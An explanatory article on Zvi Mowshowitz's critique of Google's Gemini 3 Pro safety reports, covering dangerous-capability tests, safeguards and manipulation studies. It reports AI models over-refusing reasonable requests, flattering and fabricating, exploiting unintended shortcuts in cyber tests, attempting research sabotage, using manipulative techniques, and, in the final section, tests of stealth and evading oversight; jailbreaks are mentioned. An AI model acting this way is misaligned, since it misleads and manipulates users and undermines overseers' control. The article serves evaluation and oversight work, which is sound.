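# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Gemini 3 Pro and Google's safety reporting

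## The release of Gemini 3 Pro and the safety documents Google published

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, on 18 November 2025. Within a week, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on artificial intelligence, had published two long posts about it. The first, *Gemini 3*, covers Google's two safety documents: a model card, which summarizes the model's uses, limits and test results, and a longer report on tests for severe risks. The second, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, covers the model's abilities and how it behaved with users. The second post dates from 24 November, according to johnnymo87 (2025), in *Zvi's Take on Gemini 3 vs ChatGPT 5.1 (Nov-Dec 2025)*, a summary of Mowshowitz's coverage on a code-sharing site. The first came out between the launch and that day, most likely around 21 November, the date on some test results that a reader pasted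 beneath it.

Mowshowitz usually covers a major release's safety before its capabilities. In a weekly column later that month, *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, he planned the same order for Claude Opus 4.5, from Google's competitor Anthropic, with alignment and safety on a Friday and capabilities the following Monday. He also mentions in the column that he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants in 2024 and 2025.

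Mowshowitz called Gemini 3 Pro an excellent model and was considering using it as his everyday model. He saw no catastrophic risk in it and did not think Google had made a mistake by releasing it. But he judged it seriously misaligned in ordinary use. He argued that training had pushed the model so hard towards its objectives that it made things up, flattered people and gave them answers likely to please instead of true ones. The safety report also frustrated him, and he accused Google of keeping key information out of sight. In his weekly column, he joked that his view of Gemini 3 Pro as the new state of the art had lasted about five hours, and he put Claude Opus 4.5 in its place.

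### The model

Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Gemini 3 Pro in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, together with Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google labelled the release a preview, but everyone with the Gemini app could use the model, and Pichai put the app's audience at more than 650 million people a month. It was also the first time Google had put a Gemini model into its search engine on launch day, though only paying subscribers could use it there.

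Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the technical details. Gemini 3 Pro is a new model, not a fine-tune (an earlier model trained further). It is a sparse mixture-of-experts, a network that contains many sub-networks, or "experts", and learns to send each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of them. This lets Google make the model larger without a proportional rise in the computing needed to run it. The model takes in up to 1 million tokens of text, images, audio and video at a time, and writes up to 64,000 tokens of text. Its knowledge stops at January 2025, ten months before the release. Google attributes part of the improvement over earlier Gemini models to the architecture but does not explain further, and Mowshowitz pointed this out with some sarcasm.

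The Gemini 3 Pro model card lists Google's sources of training data: public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed material, data from users of its products, data from its own business and staff, and synthetic data from other AI models. Mowshowitz summarized the pre-training part as everything that Google can legally use. The list is vague, but it is fuller than an answer Google gave to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs an index of how much AI developers disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for data acquisition methods. Google had replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and then described the types of data it held, which the graders ruled did not state the methods. The Gemini 3 Pro card does name several, including crawling and licensing.

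### The card, the framework and the framework report

The eight-page card contains technical facts, a table of benchmark scores, a section on harmful content and a one-page table on severe risks. In a very short passage on limitations, Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro may show general weaknesses of AI models, "such as hallucinations" (made-up statements presented as fact), and may sometimes be slow. The two main risks it names elsewhere in the card are jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and a possible decline in quality over long conversations.

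The table on severe risks follows a company policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). "Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day. Google first published the policy in May 2024, revised it in February 2025, and issued version 3, which applied to Gemini 3 Pro, on 22 September 2025. Its central term is the critical capability level, a level at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities the model would need.

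Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations." Each has an alert threshold, set below the critical level to warn that the model or a successor may reach that level before Google's next assessment. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer look from experts and a response plan, which may include safeguards or just more frequent testing. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the critical level in a misuse domain, Google must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against theft, put safeguards on its use, and write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a critical level, Google treats it as though it may have and adds safeguards accordingly. Google considers a model below every critical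 level acceptable to release as far as severe risk is concerned.

Version 3 covers four risk domains, plus misalignment as an exploratory fifth. In the misuse domains, the measure is uplift, which is how much more a model enables someone to do than they could without generative AI, for instance by using web search.

| Domain | Critical capability level | Meaning, in brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Uplift level 1 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |
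| Cybersecurity | Uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe harm a reasonable expectation |
| Machine learning research and development | Acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate |
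| | Automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Knows enough about its own situation, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control without further safeguards |
| | Instrumental reasoning level 2 | The same, even when someone monitors the model's written reasoning |

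The critical level for manipulation was new in version 3, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as one of the main changes. Google calls this level exploratory but still applies it when deciding whether a model is fit for release. The misalignment levels in version 3 are only illustrative, and reaching one would not automatically count as a failure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate 25-page document, gives the results for the new model. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro reached no critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, and Google kept safeguards in place there.

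The framework's scope explains much about Mowshowitz's reaction. It covers only severe harm, and its section on misalignment covers only AI agents that people might fail to control, so it doesn't address a model that flatters its users or invents a citation. Mowshowitz accepted Google's conclusion about severe harm, though not all of its reasoning. If either of Google's two documents should cover the faults he minded most, it is the model card, which mentions hallucination only briefly and doesn't mention flattery.

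### What Google published, and when

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation, available to the public in the spring of 2025, weeks before it published the safety results in a model card. According to the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and the next would come only after the 2.5 series had left preview and become generally available. The public could therefore use a model throughout its preview period with only the shorter, interim card to describe it.

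Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared on Google's public file server on 18 November, some hours before the launch, and then disappeared. Kellogg, in the Bluesky thread *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, copied out the benchmark table, noted that the link no longer worked, and about an hour later found an archived copy. Someone else posted a mirror with a note giving the time as 13:16 Central European Time. According to that note, Google had officially published the card and then pulled it, so this may have been a mistimed upload rather than a leak. The headline scores do not seem to have changed after the withdrawal, since the figures Kellogg copied for the main reasoning tests match those in Google's announcement. The card was back the same day, when Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, listed it among the launch documents.

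This was a real improvement, and a reader commenting under Mowshowitz's first post gave Google credit for it, noting that Gemini 2.5's safety results had come "a month later". Gemini 3 Pro was also released as a preview, so Google could have delayed for the same reason, but it did not. In the post, Mowshowitz objects to missing numbers and explanations, and to the lack of reports from the outside groups that had tested the model, but he doesn't complain about timing. He considers Google's handling of its content-safety results in particular worse than what Anthropic or OpenAI provide.

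The same reader also complained that Google had not named the outside testers, although it had named some in the announcement. If the testers were known, the reader argued, they could at least confirm on release day that Google's basic account was right and that they had seen nothing alarming, and leave their fuller reports for later. In the announcement, Pichai and his co-authors mention early access for the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and independent assessments by the firms Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, "and more". They refer readers to the model card for further information, but the card does not mention any of the four. In the framework report, Google DeepMind writes only of "third party evaluator(s)" in each domain, so readers cannot match the findings to the named testers. The outside groups also worked on "a similar earlier version" of the model. Google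 judged from its own capability tests that the released version was not materially different.

Google released Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 Pro reasons longer before answering, after the model's launch to allow time for more safety evaluations and feedback from testers. Google DeepMind's model card has one sentence on Deep Think's content safety and one on its severe-risk tests. Both report results consistent with those for the ordinary model, but the card gives no separate scores. Google probably added at least some of this after launch day, since the card describes the mode as a feature that the model "now" has.

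Google published no new severe-risk results for Gemini 3 Flash, a less capable model in the same family as Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro and argues that if the stronger model reached no critical level, the weaker one is unlikely to. That argument is sound as long as Flash is weaker in every domain that matters. It also fits the framework, which calls for a further assessment only when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

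The argument does not carry over to a stronger successor such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026), describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google ran the severe-risk tests again but this time published only a short summary of the results. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that "we don't get details". The omission bothered him most in machine learning research and misalignment, where Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro, some of which he found impressive, without figures to show their size. He is mistaken, or at least imprecise, when he writes that the new model reached several alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro records only one, in cybersecurity.

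Mowshowitz's complaint about 3.1 Pro was again about missing detail, not lateness. It is stronger than his earlier complaint about detail because Google had published a 25-page report with gaps in November, but published only a summary in February for a more capable model.

Google did not break its own framework by publishing less. Under the disclosure section of Google DeepMind's version 3, which was still current that February, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It may also consider telling other organisations. The section contains no promise of a public report on each model, so the framework did not require Google to publish the long report on Gemini 3 Pro or another like it.

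Google revised the framework again on 17 April 2026. The main addition, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is a set of tracked capability levels, which lead to assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities behind the misalignment levels. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places this level in a joint section with machine learning research instead of a separate exploratory one. Google DeepMind's web page about the framework refers readers to its safety reports for "the full results" of its evaluations. After the April revision, that page listed a report for one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

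## Google's tests of dangerous capabilities

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, using different methods for each. Mowshowitz accepted the findings on AI research almost entirely. He thought Google was downplaying how much the model could help with cyberattacks, and he suspected the company of changing its threshold for dangerous capability on weapons.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

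The simplest tests in this domain were multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind asked each question repeatedly and shuffled the answers to reduce the effect of chance. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and its score on the part about assembling pieces of DNA was notably higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous best model. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complicated laboratory work, did not change significantly. Google treats these scores as weak evidence. An attacker would need this sort of knowledge and a great deal more, so a low score is reassuring but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

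Google also asked the model open-ended questions covering attackers with different resources and aims. The answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that people with low to medium resources would need. In a separate exercise, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and tried to get more help from the model than the internet alone would give them. The model helped only minimally, mostly by saving them time in compiling public information. The nuclear answers were more usable than the rest, but also contained little new information. Google gives no scores for either exercise, and Mowshowitz pointed out that readers can't judge the results with certainty without them.

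The outside testers came to similar conclusions. Those who studied chemical and biological risks found the model might save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less. Those who studied radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest grade on a four-point scale that goes up to catastrophic. Like the outside testers, Google ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of the model and did limited extra testing on the final one.

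Mowshowitz was more suspicious of the threshold than of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold in this domain. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold, but Google had revised its framework between the two models. Mowshowitz quoted Gemini 3's description of the decision as "scientifically defensible but structurally risky", and he agreed with the gist. He also wrote that Google had decided things were basically fine unless a model could provide "consistent and verified details". That phrase isn't in Google's report and may be Gemini's paraphrase. Google wrote that the model generally fails to offer "novel or sufficiently complete and detailed instructions".

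Google says it made the revision because the old approach focused mainly on what a model could do in isolation, while the new one more directly assesses the extra harm expected in the real world. According to the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, Google's definition of the critical level for Gemini 2.5 Pro was significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties. The new definition also covers people with medium resources, so it isn't simply laxer. But it depends on expected harm, and Google concedes that its estimates of that harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. That makes the decision harder for outsiders to check than one based on test scores.

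Google did not say where Deep Think stood under the new threshold or where Gemini 3 Pro stood under the old one, though either disclosure could have answered most of the suspicion. Given the multiple-choice results, Gemini 3 Pro might well have crossed the old threshold. The practical consequences were small, however, because Google ran its full set of tests and kept safeguards in place anyway. Google also did not put the new threshold out of reach. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model from the cheaper Flash line crossed the weapons alert threshold in August 2026, after some of the experts testing it obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of two scenarios. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level. This is only indirect evidence about the threshold applied to Gemini 3 Pro, because Google was by then using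 the April 2026 revision of the framework.

### The laboratory trial

Mowshowitz's other worry was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. He argued that Google was relying on the model's lack of it and had no good plan for noticing when that changed. Google calls the gap between test scores and real-world risk an open question, especially where tacit knowledge matters, and says it is investing in laboratory trials. It cites preliminary results from a trial by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro gives no dangerous uplift. But it doesn't say what the results were, and Mowshowitz asked what readers were looking at.

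*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results three months later. It covers the same trial that Google described. Hong and most of the team work at Active Site, and METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, confirms that Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories. The funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the use of Gemini 2.5 also match Google's description.

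Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used low-risk materials and had an equipped laboratory but no protocols to follow. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

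Four people with AI (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but a very large one is unlikely.

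This was less uplift than most forecasters had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success on the core tasks with AI and 12% without. But so few trial participants in either group finished that the researchers calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

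The trial supports Google's conclusion about novices, at least for the models of mid-2025, but it is less reassuring about Gemini 3 Pro. The AI models did badly at the DNA assembly task, often supplying wrong sequences and materials. These were errors of written knowledge, not hands-on skill, and Gemini 3 Pro made its notable gain on LAB-Bench in the same area. The participants may also not have got the most out of the models, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image.

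Mowshowitz was right that Google relied on evidence it did not show. But an outside team ran the trial, and participants could switch freely between models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so there was no separate success rate for Gemini to publish. Mowshowitz wrote as if Google had run the trial on Gemini 2.5 and was withholding the numbers. His worry about noticing a change in tacit knowledge is harder to answer. Such trials take too long to run before every release, and four new frontier models came out during this one. METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, suggests repeating such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests.

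### Cyberattacks

Google wants to know how much cheaper a model could make a major cyberattack. Its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, broke each into seven phases, and asked specialists what each phase cost and how much of it AI might automate. Google and an outside partner then built 50 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. The challenges test the skills needed for major attacks, such as finding information about a target or avoiding detection. Twelve are hard, at the level of an experienced professional.

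Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, against six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. If the model had a 3% chance of success per attempt, it would have about a 90% chance of getting credit for the challenge (1 − 0.97^75). The score therefore shows what the model can do occasionally, which matters more when an attacker can easily retry than when a few failures would expose the attacker.

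The number of attempts also differed between models:

| Model | Attempts at each hard challenge | Chance of at least one success, at 3% per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | Over 99% |

Google writes that Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts than earlier models, but by Google's own figures it had fewer than 2.5 Pro or 2.5 Flash, so extra attempts can't explain its lead over those two. Better test conditions might explain part of the lead. Gemini 3 Pro could take more than the 40 steps per attempt that earlier models were allowed, though Google doesn't say how many. Only Gemini 3 Pro had web search, a tool for reading long files, and Python on Windows systems. Google acknowledges that these differences prevent a strict comparison, and says it cares more about measuring its newest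 models accurately.

In two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Mowshowitz thought this made the result more troubling, since the model had in effect hacked the test itself, and he thought Google had missed the point. That seems fair as a comment on the model's skill. But he overstated Google's finding when he wrote that it had confirmed the model could have won without the shortcuts. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the model was "likely capable" of doing so. Without those two challenges, the score would be nine, still well above six.

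A score of 11 out of 12 put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. Google's evidence that it was still below the critical level came largely from a newer set of 13 challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages, such as breaking into one machine, mapping the network and then breaking into another. The model completed none of them from start to finish. Mowshowitz mocked this as a test that the model conveniently fails and that Google "aren't showing you at all". Google does give the score and describe the design, and it says it hopes to publish more details. But the score doesn't show how far the model got in each attack. That matters because a model could complete most of an attack and still score zero, and by Google's own account even partial automation can make attacks cheaper.

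The outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, including basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but had more trouble with hard ones. Mowshowitz concluded from all this and from Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks that the model "likely provides substantial cyberattack uplift". This is plausible, but neither he nor Google measured it. That would require comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't, and Google's challenges test the model by itself. Anthropic's reports are also weak evidence about a Google model. His claim is compatible with Google's finding, since a model could be very useful to attackers without reaching the critical level.

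Google's later results fit a steady rise in ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the critical level. Google put Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same position in August. It was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026, and at first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. These later developments suggest that Mowshowitz was right to worry about the trend, but they don't prove that Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers substantial help in November 2025.

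### Machine learning research

Mowshowitz considered this domain the most important, and he believed what Google reported about it. Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access and scored the model on the other five, where a human-written solution scores 1. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and got roughly double their score on the other two. Google reported that its overall score was "substantially below the alert threshold".

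Mowshowitz noted that the model now beat humans on two of the five tasks and was close on a third, and that it "had two hours to match what a human did in eight". Each attempt did last two hours, but Google gave the model a budget of 16 attempts per task, or 32 hours in total, four times the human's eight. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and on most tasks used the best score in each sample. The exception is a task called Scaling Law Experiment, where the model has no access to its scores and so can't choose its best attempt. Google averaged the attempts on that task, so the two-hour comparison is reasonable there.

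In November, Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's overall score on RE-Bench or the alert threshold. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card later gave the score as an average of 1.04, slightly better than the human-written solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 and was still below the alert threshold. Google had argued that because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. That argument now looks a little weaker, since a score level with the human solutions is hard to call poor. Still, doing well on five short tasks is far from doing all the work of a research team, and Mowshowitz's view that the model was not close to real trouble here remains reasonable.

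Google describes outside tests in every domain, but Mowshowitz found it odd that this was where it had used outside testers. These testers looked at whether the model could sabotage AI research, for instance by interfering with work on its successors. They found it more capable of this than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way by itself while Google was using it internally, and Google's experts and Mowshowitz agreed.

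### Safeguards

Google released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, which it says "may include" filters on users' requests and further training to keep answers within its policies. They are meant to block answers that would give concrete help with an attack, while still allowing textbook information and defensive work, such as analysing a publicly known vulnerability. Google also says that teams inside and outside the company continually test the safeguards, including against jailbreaks, and that it uses their feedback to improve them. It gives no results from these tests, and Mowshowitz commented, "Sorry, Google is not telling".

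This is his strongest complaint about the three domains. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google's assurance rests partly on its statement that the safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed". Google mentions using its study of past attacks to estimate how well the safeguards work, but it doesn't publish the estimate. Mowshowitz mentions that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, got past them right away, as he does with every new model. One expert's success doesn't show how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to do the same, and Google's unpublished estimate might have helped to show this.

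Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on safeguards, with sections on filtering, monitoring after launch and restricted access. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomed the report's 217 pages but complained that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

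## Google's tests of refusals, manipulation and deception

### Content safety and refusals

Google DeepMind's model card has a small table on everyday safety. Most of it concerns Google's content policies, which forbid things like hate speech, the promotion of suicide, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. One row covers the opposite fault, refusing requests the model could safely answer. Google ran automated tests on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro but published only the difference between their results.

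| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text safety | −10.4% | Better: fewer policy violations |
| Safety across several languages | +0.2%, "non-egregious" | Slightly worse |
| Safety of text answers to images | +3.1%, "non-egregious" | Worse |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7%, "non-egregious" | Worse: more needless refusals |

Tone is the only row for which Google says in words that a higher score is better. It uses green and red for the others. Mowshowitz read the refusals figure as a decline, which is consistent with Google's use of the label "non-egregious" for losses. However, Google describes the refusals test as a measure of the model's ability to answer borderline prompts, which could suggest that a rise is good.

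Mowshowitz objected that Google gave the percentage by which a result had worsened and a reassuring label, but not the underlying rate. Google calls the changes "absolute", which presumably means percentage points. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have failed at least 10.4% of the text tests, but Gemini 3 Pro could be failing almost none or a great many. Earlier model cards don't help, because Google DeepMind has since changed the tests and warns that the results aren't directly comparable.

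The label has some basis. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. But Google doesn't say how many were false positives, which are mistakes by the automated grader, and how many were real but non-egregious violations. The label is even less useful for refusals, because the reviewers were looking for egregious or dangerous material, which a needless refusal is unlikely to contain.

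Google's human testers, who work outside the model's development team, reported more reassuring results. Gemini 3 Pro met Google's launch requirements on child safety and did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on content policies generally. Mowshowitz agreed that text safety, where the model had improved, was the most important category. The refusals disappointed him because Gemini models had long turned down reasonable requests, and he thought the most likely cause was excessive caution at Google.

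### The manipulation study

Mowshowitz was glad that Google tested for manipulation, but he was much less impressed by the test itself. Other major developers did not treat manipulation as a top-level risk, and he thought they were wrong. Google kept it among the misuse domains in version 3.1 of its DeepMind framework.

Google took its concepts from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken their ability to decide for themselves. Manipulation can harm people through the process, by undermining their autonomy, and through the outcome, such as lost money. Because Google's critical capability level concerns outcomes, Google relied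 mainly on a test of efficacy (how far the model changes what people believe and do) and less on propensity (how often it tries to manipulate them).

For the efficacy test, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot. Google had instructed it to win them over to a position and had given it manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position instead. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and Google measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

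Google reported the results as odds ratios, which here compare the odds in the chatbot group with those in the flashcard group. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Mowshowitz quoted two ratios, 3.44 and 3.57, and complained that they could mean anything from nearly universal success to almost none.

He was right. If the flashcards change the minds of a share *p* of people, a chatbot with an odds ratio of 3.5 changes the minds of a share 3.5*p* / (1 + 2.5*p*). A baseline of 1% becomes about 3.4%, 10% becomes 28%, and 50% becomes 78%. The chatbot therefore changes the minds of two or three more people in a hundred at the 1% baseline, and 28 more at the 50% baseline.

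Mowshowitz added that the original paper behind the study had published its baseline numbers, and he concluded that Google did not want people to know how effective the model was. It isn't clear which paper he meant. Google cites El-Sayed and colleagues for the manipulative techniques, but their paper sets out definitions, harms and possible remedies and does not report an experiment with a baseline.

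### The larger study

Four months later, Google did publish baselines for a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. A third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques as well.

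The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model also told to manipulate | Odds ratio, last group against cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

The finance ratio happens to match one of those that Mowshowitz quoted, and here it meant that 65% of people switched instead of 35%. That is a large effect, but the baseline for the November study is still missing. The earlier study involved petitions and donations, so it more closely resembled the public policy experiments, where the effect was smaller.

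People's actions generally changed less than their beliefs. On public policy, 12% of those who read cards agreed to donate part of their payment, as did 15% of those who talked to the model when it had manipulative instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer in finance, where the share willing to stake a bonus on their chosen investment rose from 52% to 62%.

Akbulut and colleagues also addressed one of Mowshowitz's better objections. In November, Google had told the model to persuade people and had also told it that it could use manipulative techniques, so nobody could tell how much the techniques added. In the later experiments, the techniques made no significant difference to how many people switched sides on finance or public policy. They did make a difference on health, where the model without them did no better than the cards. The comparison is imperfect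 because 8.8% of the model's responses in the policy conversations contained manipulation even without the instruction to use it.

Mowshowitz misdescribed Google's control group. He wrote that the control model helped users reach a decision, but that was the control in the propensity test, which used simulated users. The control group in the human study had no model to talk to, and their cards contained arguments, so he was also wrong to describe the comparison as having no persuasion at all. The design was even less controlled than he thought, because only one group had a conversation.

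### Statistical power and missing results

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures, but not from each other. Mowshowitz objected that the changes in belief certainly looked significant, and that if they weren't, the study was too small to rely on. Google largely agreed with him if he meant the comparison with the flashcards, but if he meant the gap between the two models, his point about the study's size is a good one.

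Google doesn't make clear whether 421 people talked to each model or were split between the two. With 421 people per model, a standard calculation shows that the study would reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more, at success rates near 50%. With half as many per model, the difference would have to be about 14 points. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor without the study showing it. Mowshowitz observed that the new model was worse at changing behaviour and wondered whether it had refused to try, but the drop may just be chance.

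Mowshowitz was angriest about the results on Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate. Google DeepMind wrote that the model used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade, but gave no figures. He called this "maddening and alarming" and inferred that the numbers must be bad.

Akbulut and colleagues later published some figures. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative technique when its instructions called for them. The most common were appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on other groups. In conversations with simulated users, the rate was 64.5% with those instructions and 22.3% when the model was told only to persuade. It fell to 1.9% when the model was asked to help the user decide, which is the closest of these conditions to ordinary use. That isn't as bad as Mowshowitz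 feared, but there is no matching figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so his question about how much worse the new model was remains open.

These rates also depend on an AI model that judged the responses. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult examples. More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups were associated with more.

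Google had no outside test of efficacy, which Mowshowitz found odd because efficacy was the measure Google cared about most. The outside testers instead sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Google DeepMind said they found a "low" rate of overtly harmful responses, but again gave no number.

A later independent test was much less favourable. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did so on extreme topics. Both findings could be right if few of Google's 75,000 prompts asked for persuasion so directly, but Google doesn't describe the prompts in enough detail to check.

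Mowshowitz's broadest criticism was that the tests involved short conversations with a stranger's chatbot, in what users knew was an experiment. He worries more about people who let an AI adviser manage their work and personal lives for a long time. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are removed from real life and leave out companionship and romance. Google's finding that the model "did not near alert thresholds" therefore applies only to brief conversations, and Google doesn't say what the thresholds were.

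### Stealth and strategic deception

Google's misalignment tests measure situational awareness, which is a model's ability to understand its own situation, and stealth, which is its ability to evade basic oversight. A similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google DeepMind found these results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Mowshowitz didn't find the scores frightening, but he thought the section had the wrong name, arguing that these abilities aren't misalignment, though they make a misaligned model more dangerous.

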